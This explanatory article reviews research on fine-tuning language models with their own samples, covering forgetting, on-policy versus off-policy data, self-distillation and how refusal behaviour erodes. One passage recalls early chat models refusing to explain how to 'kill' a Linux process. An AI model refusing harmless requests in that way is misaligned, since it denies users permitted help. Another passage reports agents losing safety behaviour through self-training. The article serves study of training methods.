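# How training a language model on its own samples affects its safety behavior and its capabilities

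## What does it mean to train a model on its own samples?

Training a language model on its own samples means generating responses with the model and then using them to update its weights. Developers do this partly to save money. A model can write many solutions to a math problem and a program can pick out the correct ones, which gives developers training examples without paying people to write them. Researchers are also interested because further training often damages some of a model's existing abilities, and several studies find less damage when the training text comes from the model itself. It is less clear whether this protection extends to safety behavior, especially refusing harmful requests.

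### Tokens, responses and policies

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it:

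π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The distribution over responses to a prompt, written π, is the model's *policy*. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

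Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so it is usually more useful to add up the probabilities of all responses of one kind. For example, the chance that a model refuses a given prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the refusals it could write. These probabilities also depend on sampling settings such as temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the policy unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so the model's most common habits are overrepresented in the samples.

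### What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, answered George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training called post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

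*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest of these methods. Developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model to make each token of those responses more probable. They do this by minimizing the sum of −log π over the tokens. A token that the model already gave a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to this sum, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Text that the model would rarely write therefore pushes it to change much more than text in its own style.

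In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the model writes the responses itself. A person, a program or a second model then scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side:

- SFT minimizes −E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from a fixed outside source.
- RL minimizes −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π itself.

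E is an average over prompts and responses, and A is the advantage, the score of a response relative to other responses to the same prompt. The formulas differ in where the response y comes from and whether it is weighted. Because A can be negative, RL can lower the probability of bad responses, which plain SFT cannot do directly. Many versions of RL also subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

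### How developers train refusals in

A *refusal* is a response that declines a request the developers trained the model to treat as harmful. Developers usually teach refusals during SFT by mixing harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal, into ordinary instruction data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making these pairs about 5% of the data is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers can also use preference methods, which train on comparisons between better and worse responses.

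In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse using ordinary SFT, SFT on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, and preference optimization. Training on reasoning produced a distinct internal computation of refusal in all three models. Two models with the same refusal rate may therefore compute refusal differently, and later training may not affect them equally.

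Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Lambert recalls that early chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, on the ground that they could not help harm a living being. A good measure of safety has to distinguish such mistaken refusals from justified ones.

Developers can build safety behavior into pretraining, and refusal is no longer the only safe response they aim for. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models with regular safety reflection built into pretraining. On one test, before any SFT, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the baseline model, 2.92% against the modified one, and 1.01% against a further variant. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 Thinking on what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe completion. This approach centers on the safety of the output, so a model trained this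 way can refuse less often without being less safe.

### From outside text to fresh samples

Training data for a new task varies widely in how closely it resembles the model's own output. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares four sources of data, which can be ordered by this resemblance.

Text written by people or by another model is the furthest from a model's own samples. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* uses the term *off-model* for the output of a different model, and the term fits human writing too.

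Samples drawn once from the initial model, before training starts, are one step closer. Chen and colleagues trained the model on only the correct samples, a procedure they call *Self-SFT*. They describe it as a typical first step in post-training when there are no human labels.

Iterative-SFT, as Chen and colleagues call it, comes closer still. The model writes a new set of responses at the start of every epoch, that is, every pass through the training prompts. This is a simple case of a *self-training loop*, in which a model repeatedly produces data and then trains on it.

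At one extreme, the model writes new responses for every update of its parameters. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually works this way, as does one form of *self-distillation*. In that form, the model answers a prompt, and a copy of the model that can also see a worked example assigns probabilities to each token in that answer. The model is then trained to match those probabilities.

Only the last arrangement is fully *on-policy*, meaning that the current model generates the responses. All other data is *off-policy*, including the model's own older samples. Lambert notes that RL researchers reserve "on-policy" for data from the exact current model, while much of the literature on preference training also uses it for anything the same version of the model wrote before the training stage began. The strict sense is better for studying forgetting, because the first update changes the policy, so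 samples stored before it are still self-generated but no longer on-policy.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes an experiment in which researchers sampled responses from Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 1 and ran SFT on the same model with the unedited responses. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The researchers' explanation is that the samples match the model's distribution exactly on average, but any finite batch differs from it a little. Training on the first batch therefore changes the model slightly, so the remaining samples come from an earlier version of the model than the one being trained.

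Filtering creates a mismatch between the data and the policy even before the first update. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems and its developers discard the wrong answers. The remaining data is 100% correct, so it no longer matches the policy. This mismatch is deliberate because it teaches the model the task. But any such selection, whether by filter, reward or low temperature, may also favor features that nobody meant to teach.

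Data can also be off-policy without being off-model. The LessWrong post reports an experiment in which models wrote answers under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then trained on those answers with the instruction removed. The models would hardly ever write that way under the normal prompt, so the data was off-policy. Capabilities suffered little or not at all, except on an instruction-following score that directly penalizes pirate mannerisms. An experiment that changes both who wrote the text and how well it matches the current policy cannot show which change mattered.

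### Measuring forgetting

*Forgetting* is a fall in performance on tasks or behaviors that were not the target of training. Chen and colleagues compute it as accuracy before training minus accuracy after, averaged over the tasks outside the target. Suppose developers train a model on chemistry and test it on three other things:

| Test | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
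| Coding | 60% | 61% | −1 point |
| Refusing harmful prompts | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The average drop is 5 points, and nearly all of it comes from lost refusals. The model now fails on 25% of harmful prompts, up from 10%. Chen and colleagues include two safety tests among their non-target tasks, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) includes the same two in a suite of nine categories. It is hard to judge refusals from either study's average without looking at the separate scores.

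A model can show this kind of drop in test performance without having lost the underlying ability. In the LessWrong post's experiments, a small amount of training on the model's own earlier responses, on topics unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of the lost performance.

### KL divergence in both directions

Accuracy records which tasks a model still passes. To measure how far the policy itself has moved, researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

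KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions, because it averages over outcomes drawn from the first one.

Take a borderline prompt with two possible outcomes, refusing and complying. The old model does each half the time. After training, the new model refuses with probability 0.01 and complies with probability 0.99. With natural logarithms:

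- KL(old‖new) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61
- KL(new‖old) = 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The first figure is large because half of the old model's responses are refusals, which the new model almost never gives. The second averages over the new model's responses, which include few refusals, so their disappearance affects it less. On a plainly harmful prompt, the second figure can be larger, for example if the old model refused with probability 0.99 and the new one refuses half the time.

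Post-training uses both directions of KL divergence. Minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing KL(data‖model), the *forward* direction, because the loss and the divergence differ only by a constant. RL with a penalty for moving away from the initial model is equivalent to minimizing KL(model‖target), the *reverse* direction, where the target is the initial policy reweighted toward high-reward responses. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL divergence to predict forgetting. They compute KL(initial‖trained) on prompts from the new task, so they need no data from the old tasks.

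### Three claims that are easily merged

Discussions of self-generated data tend to run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

One claim is that training a model on its own samples causes less forgetting overall. Comparisons of SFT with RL, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, support this when the model generates new samples during training. Samples drawn once at the start give much weaker protection. Joshi and colleagues dispute that on-policy data makes the difference, because ordinary SFT on outside demonstrations caused little forgetting when they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches.

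The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on its own samples preserves safety. Less forgetting overall does not guarantee it, since a method can have a low average drop and still lose refusals, as the chemistry example shows. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that a small Llama model became far less harmful when trained on its own answers to everyday questions than when trained on the answers supplied with the datasets, though it still ended slightly less safe than it began. But Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that safety scores fell in every model they tested that had trained on self-generated data.

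The last claim is that the model loses its safety behavior but keeps its capabilities. Unlike the other claims, which compare kinds of training data, this one compares two kinds of loss within one model. It often comes with the argument that refusals are vulnerable because they are rare among all the model's responses, however often it refuses harmful prompts. There is little evidence so far for such a selective loss. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, scores fell most on tests that require a written response, which included coding, mathematics and instruction following as well as the two safety tests. Multiple-choice scores held comparatively steady. A study that compares a refusal test with a multiple-choice knowledge test could therefore report that only safety was lost, even though the model had also become worse at writing code.

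## Does self-generated data cause less forgetting?

Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. both attribute the low forgetting of RL to on-policy data, which Joshi et al. later disputed. Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the question of whether fresh samples reduce forgetting when other settings stay the same from the question of whether developers need them to avoid forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning against outside text

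Chen and colleagues used four models that could already follow instructions: Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three tasks at a time. IFEval tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and Countdown requires combining a list of numbers into an equation that reaches a target number. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on a set of math problems called MATH, and on two safety tests.

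SFT used responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, filtered for correctness. RL used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes five responses to each prompt. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the update depends on how each reward compares with the group's average. These are the results for the larger models, in percentage points. A negative drop means that performance on the other tasks improved.

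| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

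SFT improved performance on IFEval more than GRPO did, but it caused much more forgetting in Llama. On MMLU, Llama improved more with GRPO and did no worse on other tasks.

The most extreme result came from a chat test in which a judge compared the model's responses with those of GPT-4. Llama 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown, and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. Joshi and colleagues found that the released Countdown demonstrations contain no reasoning, so SFT may have taught the model to give bare answers to everything. This, rather than who wrote the training text, may be the main reason for the drop.

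Besides using the model's own samples, GRPO differs from SFT in that it weights each response by its advantage and usually includes a KL penalty. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the balance between the gain on the trained task and the drop on other tasks stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which uses the raw reward instead of an advantage estimate. After training on MMLU or Countdown, the average on other tasks did not fall for either of the larger models. After training on IFEval, it fell by 7.7 points for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen. These drops were larger than with GRPO but much smaller than with SFT, especially for Llama.

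The REINFORCE test has a weakness, because training that barely improves a model usually causes little forgetting. On Countdown, REINFORCE raised Llama's score by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. The MMLU result is more convincing because REINFORCE raised Llama's score by 8.6 points with no loss on other tasks, while SFT raised it by 11.1 points but lost 38.5 elsewhere.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with unequal learning more systematically. They trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples in each update) and schedules. For each method, they then plotted the best retention of old abilities that any run achieved at a given score on the new task. The language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, learned math, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. As the new score rose, the average on six older benchmarks hardly moved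 with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply for math, where even small gains came with considerable losses on the older benchmarks. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

These RL runs had no KL penalty. Their learning rates (1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵) were within the range tried for SFT (1×10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁵), so a lower learning rate does not explain why RL did better.

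RL also learns from wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of fresh samples, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed outside data | SFT | SimPO, a preference method |

The two methods in the upper row retained old abilities better, and it made little difference whether they used wrong answers. 1–0 Reinforce is especially informative because it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples for every update.

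Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar gap when a 7B vision-language model learned seven tasks in succession. With SFT, accuracy on one early task, ScienceQA, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. Accuracy on MMMU, a general test, fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with SFT and rose to 54.2% with RL. However, the learning rate was ten times higher for SFT (1×10⁻⁵) than for RL (1×10⁻⁶), so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from the training method. Lai and colleagues also give a different explanation for the gap, which is that RL concentrates its updates on problems the model can already partly solve.

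### Samples drawn once and samples renewed

It would be easy to conclude that a model can safely learn from anything it wrote itself. The Self-SFT runs by Chen and colleagues, which drew five samples per prompt from the initial model, contradict this. For the two smaller models the researchers reported these drops on other tasks:

| Model and target task | SFT on 70B output | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
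| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT caused less forgetting than training on the 70B model's output in three of the six cases and more in the other three. The average drop was 17.2 points with Self-SFT, 21.2 with the 70B model's output and about half a point with GRPO. Self-SFT's small advantage over the 70B model's output comes mostly from IFEval and one of the Countdown runs. On MMLU, Self-SFT caused more forgetting in both models.

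*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports mixed results from a related procedure. EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B each wrote 64 responses to every prompt, in seven languages. A separate reward model scored the responses, and the researchers ran SFT on the best one for each prompt. For comparison, they ran SFT on existing instruction data, most of it machine-translated.

When the training data mixed all the languages, the instruction data lowered the 9B model's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points, depending on the language. Training on its own best responses changed its scores by between −2.7 and +5.0 points. The 3B model got worse in every language after training on its own best responses, by 4.5 to 10.5 points, and in three of the seven it lost more than it had with the instruction data. Its responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the 9B model, which may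 partly explain the losses.

Zhang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization on pairs of self-generated responses, and neither model lost more than 1.3 points in any language. But they used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, one-fortieth of their rate for SFT, so the comparison has the same problem as Lai and colleagues' comparison.

Drawing new samples every epoch reduced forgetting much more than generating the model's own text once. Chen and colleagues tested this procedure, Iterative-SFT, on the Qwen models, training them until they matched the target accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's output. On both IFEval and MMLU, the models reached that accuracy with little or no forgetting. This is the study's best evidence that fresh samples matter, because Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT differ mainly in when the model writes the text. They share the same model, loss function and kind of filter,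 and probably the same learning rate, since the paper lists one per model. Iterative-SFT also trained for longer, which would ordinarily lead to more forgetting.

Data can reduce forgetting without being strictly on-policy. Chen and colleagues saved the responses a model produced during a GRPO run and later used them for ordinary SFT. The model trained this way learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than the one trained with GRPO. In *RL's Razor*, SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

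In a small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, any even digit counted as correct for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd one. Because several answers were correct for each image, they could calculate the correct labels closest to the network's initial predictions. SFT on those labels damaged the network's performance on clothing even less than RL did. So even the work that favors on-policy training includes cases in which fixed data did as well or better.

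### Learning from demonstrations by self-distillation

RL needs some way to score answers. Developers often have only demonstrations, meaning example responses from an expert or a stronger model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a way to use demonstrations while still training on the model's own samples. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. It relies on *in-context learning*, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. For each training prompt x and demonstration c, the method works as follows:

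1. The model being trained, called the student, receives x and writes a response y.
2. A copy of the model, called the teacher, receives x together with c and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. At every position in y, the teacher computes a probability for each possible next token, given x, c and the part of y that comes before.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities, which it computes without c, toward the teacher's.

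Suppose the student is writing a call to a weather tool and gives the correct function name a probability of 0.3 at some point. The teacher, with a correct call in its prompt, gives the same name 0.9. The update raises the student's figure. Where the two already agree, little changes. The loss adds up the disagreement over the whole response:

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π_teacher(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x).

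Here θ stands for the student's weights, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before position t. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with the KL divergence from student to teacher, but the opposite direction, used here, worked better in practice. SDFT is on-policy because the student generates y, even though its loss uses the KL direction usually associated with SFT.

The teacher follows the student slowly. After each update, the teacher's new weights are α times the student's weights plus (1 − α) times the teacher's old weights, with α between 0.01 and 0.05. A teacher that never changed gave worse results because it did not benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

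A demonstration in the prompt makes the teacher much better at the task without making it very different from the original model. On the tool-use data, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of problems without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations.

In the main experiments, SFT raised the same model's chemistry accuracy from 32.1% to 66.2%, but its average on six older benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 53.4%. SDFT raised chemistry accuracy to 70.2%, and the average fell only to 64.5%. The average was also higher with SDFT than with SFT after training on tool use (65.4% against 56.0%) and on medical questions (65.4% against 60.2%), and the model also learned both tasks better with SDFT.

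The researchers then trained one model on all three tasks in turn. With SFT, each skill improved during its own stage and declined as soon as the next stage began. With SDFT, the model kept the earlier skills while it learned the later ones.

In another experiment, researchers took a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers and trained it on medical data that contained no reasoning. After SFT, its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses shrank from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. After SDFT, its accuracy was 43.7% and its responses were still about 4,200 tokens long. In this case, the demonstrations in the prompt evidently conveyed the content of the answers without making the model copy their style.

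Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a good teacher is enough without the student's own samples by having the teacher write the responses and training the student on that fixed set. The student learned tool use better than with ordinary SFT but not as well as with SDFT. They present this as evidence about learning the new task, so it doesn't show whether a fixed set from the same teacher would also have caused more forgetting than SDFT.

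SDFT has some practical drawbacks. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times the training time. With a 3B model, it taught chemistry less well than SFT because the small model learned too little from the demonstrations in its prompt, but SDFT was four points ahead at 7B and seven at 14B. The student can also pick up unintended habits from the teacher, such as writing "Based on the text..." when its own prompt contains no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens suppressed this.

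### The learning-rate dispute

For each method in the self-distillation study, the researchers tried several settings and reported the run with the best score on the new task. This is normal practice when only the new task matters, but it can be misleading in a study of forgetting, because the run with the best score may also have caused the most forgetting.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already linked forgetting to the learning rate in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained models on medical calculations and on matching products to shopping queries. With a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, the models kept much more of their general ability than at higher rates, and they usually learned the new task about as well. They noted that many of the studies that had reported severe forgetting used rates of 5×10⁻⁶ or 2×10⁻⁵.

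Lin and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, a limit on the damage:

increase in loss on old data ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Δ is the improvement that developers require on the new data, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first. Consistent with this, the researchers found that low learning rates reduced forgetting but did not always eliminate it.

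Joshi and colleagues used this to directly challenge the case for on-policy data. They first returned to tool use with Qwen 2.5 7B, which averaged 64.97% on the older benchmarks before training. With a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, SFT reached 67.35% on tool use, but the older average fell to 54.26%. With a rate of 1×10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, it reached 66.32%, and the older average was 63.54%. The second setting scored 9.27 points higher on the older benchmarks and 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. The self-distillation study had included both settings in its search, but selecting by tool-use score alone favors the first.

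They then reran part of the study by Chen and colleagues using the released data. Each table cell shows the change on the target task, followed by the change on the other tasks.

| Model and target task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower rate and smaller batches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
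| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The first row repeats the case where SFT had looked worst. With new settings, SFT on another model's text did as well as GRPO and caused no forgetting. For the 1B model, GRPO still retained more, but the gap shrank from more than 20 points to under four. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO at only one setting in each case, so its results might also have improved with tuning.

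The original settings are a little unclear. The paper by Chen and colleagues gives a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ for the 8B model, but their released training script uses 5×10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues used the script's rate and reproduced the heavy losses.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and reached a different conclusion. When they cut the rate for Self-SFT from 1×10⁻⁴ to 1×10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but never reached the same target score, even after ten epochs. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues trained on the initial model's own samples, which can only contain solutions the model already finds some of the time, while the other finding comes from training on a stronger model's responses with much smaller batches.

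Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with SDFT at seven learning rates and three batch sizes. With both methods, raising the learning rate made the model forget more and, up to a point, learn more. At high rates SDFT also caused severe forgetting, so on-policy samples do not protect a model at every setting. But forgetting grew from mild to severe over a wider range of learning rates with SDFT than with SFT, and on two of the three tasks it was clearly smaller with SDFT even at the top of the range.

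For each method, the researchers then picked the run with the highest sum of gain and retention. The tasks were chemistry, tool use and the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a multiple-choice law exam.

| Task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| MBE | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT perform about equally on chemistry and tool use. On MBE, SDFT learns more and forgets less. Its advantage is clearer among runs that lost no more than three points elsewhere, where the best SDFT run gained 18.5 points on MBE and the best SFT run gained 7.3. With a 14B model, SFT was again competitive on chemistry and tool use but behind on MBE. Many MBE test questions are reworded training questions, so both methods' scores partly reflect memorization.

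Choosing the SFT run with the best chemistry score, without considering retention, would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 points elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues also revisited training in sequence, with chemistry followed by tool use but without the medical data, which was unavailable. When they kept the learning rate at 5×10⁻⁵ throughout, as the original study's team confirmed it had done, SFT on tool use erased much of what the model had learned about chemistry. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size for the tool-use stage alone, the model retained its chemistry knowledge and general abilities about as well as with SDFT.

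Some of the conflict remains unexplained. Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting that the self-distillation study reported for SFT, even when they selected runs by new-task score alone, and they do not know why. *RL's Razor* is also hard to fit into their account. It compared the best runs from a wide search that included a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, and SFT still did worse than RL. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT part of that search on the chemistry data with 7B and 14B models, and high accuracy still came with substantial forgetting. On the same data, Joshi and colleagues reached 68.6% accuracy with a 7B model that lost only 1.4 points elsewhere.

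### Is on-policy data necessary?

The evidence does not show that a model must train on its own current samples to avoid forgetting. SFT on a larger model's responses improved Llama 8B's MMLU score as much as GRPO did, without causing forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, training on fixed labels caused less forgetting than RL.

Other changes to SFT can also reduce forgetting. Lin and colleagues gave less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Averaged over three models, this raised general scores from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered scores on the medical task from 53.4% to 50.1%. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* describes a related method that limits the influence of such tokens. It reduced forgetting by 11.54% compared with standard SFT.

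The case for on-policy data as a useful safeguard is much stronger. Iterative-SFT caused little forgetting where Self-SFT caused a lot, and the four-way comparison on chemistry also favored fresh samples. Joshi and colleagues themselves found that SDFT works over a wider range of settings, so a developer who has to guess the learning rate is less likely to ruin a model with SDFT than with SFT. Such mistakes seem to be common. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that general abilities were 33.2 points lower on average after SFT.

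The safeguard matters more when developers cannot test everything they want to keep, because careful tuning works only if someone measures the old abilities. Joshi and colleagues reduced the effort this takes. Three benchmarks (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusals) led to the same choices as their full set of nine, and a simple search needed four training runs per task instead of 21, although on MBE it ended with a noticeably worse run. But they found no way to identify harmful runs without testing old abilities, because neither the size of the change in the weights nor the loss on the new task distinguished them from harmless ones. They do not mention trying the KL divergence on the new task, which Shenfeld and colleagues had proposed as a predictor.

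Joshi and colleagues did not test Self-SFT or Iterative-SFT, so nobody in this dispute has compared a model's own samples with outside text with training on each tuned for retention. Such an experiment would use the same prompts and filter, and vary only the source of the responses and how recently they were written. It would tune the learning rate separately for each kind of data.

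## Why would a model's own samples disturb it less?

A simple explanation is that, on average, a model's own samples contain nothing for it to learn. This is exactly true only under narrow conditions, and any useful training breaks at least one of them. The explanation is still a good baseline because it narrows down where changes in the model can come from.

### The average update is zero

SFT raises log π(y | x) for each training response y. Suppose the current model writes y at a temperature of 1 and nobody filters the results. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The average update then points in the direction

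E[∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x)

= Σ ∇π(y | x)

= ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The second line follows because the gradient of log π is ∇π divided by π. The third follows because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

Suppose a model complies with a prompt with probability 0.8 and refuses with probability 0.2, and a single parameter, the log-odds of complying, determines both probabilities. Training on a compliant response raises the log-odds by 0.2 times the learning rate, and training on a refusal lowers them by 0.8 times the learning rate. In units of the learning rate, the average change over the model's own samples is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, because refusals are sampled less often but each one has a larger effect. The average would also be zero if the model refused 1% of the time, so rarity alone does not systematically make refusals less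 likely.

Sampling and training at different temperatures can break this balance. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own unfiltered answers to math problems. They show that the average push on the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, is (b − p)/τ, where b is the next-token distribution at the sampling temperature, p is the distribution at the training temperature, and τ is the training temperature. The push is zero when the two temperatures match. If each response in the example were a single token, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and training at 1 would turn the 80/20 split into 94/6 in the samples, and the average push would be 0.14 toward complying.

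Training software often averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which also biases the average push because it gives shorter responses extra weight. If the refusal had one token and the compliant answer two, and each batch held one response, the average push would be 0.08 toward refusing. The bias is much smaller in large batches, because a single response hardly affects the total number of tokens.

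In real training runs, the effect is not exactly zero. When Li and colleagues kept both temperatures at 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a combined measure of six math benchmarks rose from 38.2 to 44.6. With a lower sampling temperature at the start, it reached 55.0. Token averaging may explain part of the smaller gain. Making two updates per batch may also have contributed, because the second update used samples from a slightly older version of the model. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the best score.

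### Noise, and the pull of frozen samples

Even when the updates average to zero, they still add noise. In the 80/20 example, each response moves the model one way or the other. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduce these movements but don't eliminate them.

With fresh samples, nothing corrects an accidental change. If a run of compliant responses moves the model to 85/15, the average update is still zero, so the model has no tendency to return to 80/20 and can drift over many updates.

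Samples from the frozen initial model do pull it back. They still contain 80% compliant responses, so once the model has reached 85%, the average push is 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05. Li and colleagues derive a general version for small differences in the weights:

average update ≈ −F(u − v).

Here u − v is the difference between the weights of the model being trained and those of the model that generated the samples. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly changes in the weights affect the policy.

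In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the initial model kept writing new responses throughout training, while in the comparison run the updated model wrote them. The student in the first run ended at 40.7% on a set of 500 math problems, and the student in the comparison run ended at 65.0%. The first student's score had also declined during training, as one would expect if the samples were pulling it back toward the initial model. Li and colleagues caution that their formula does not establish this pull as the cause.

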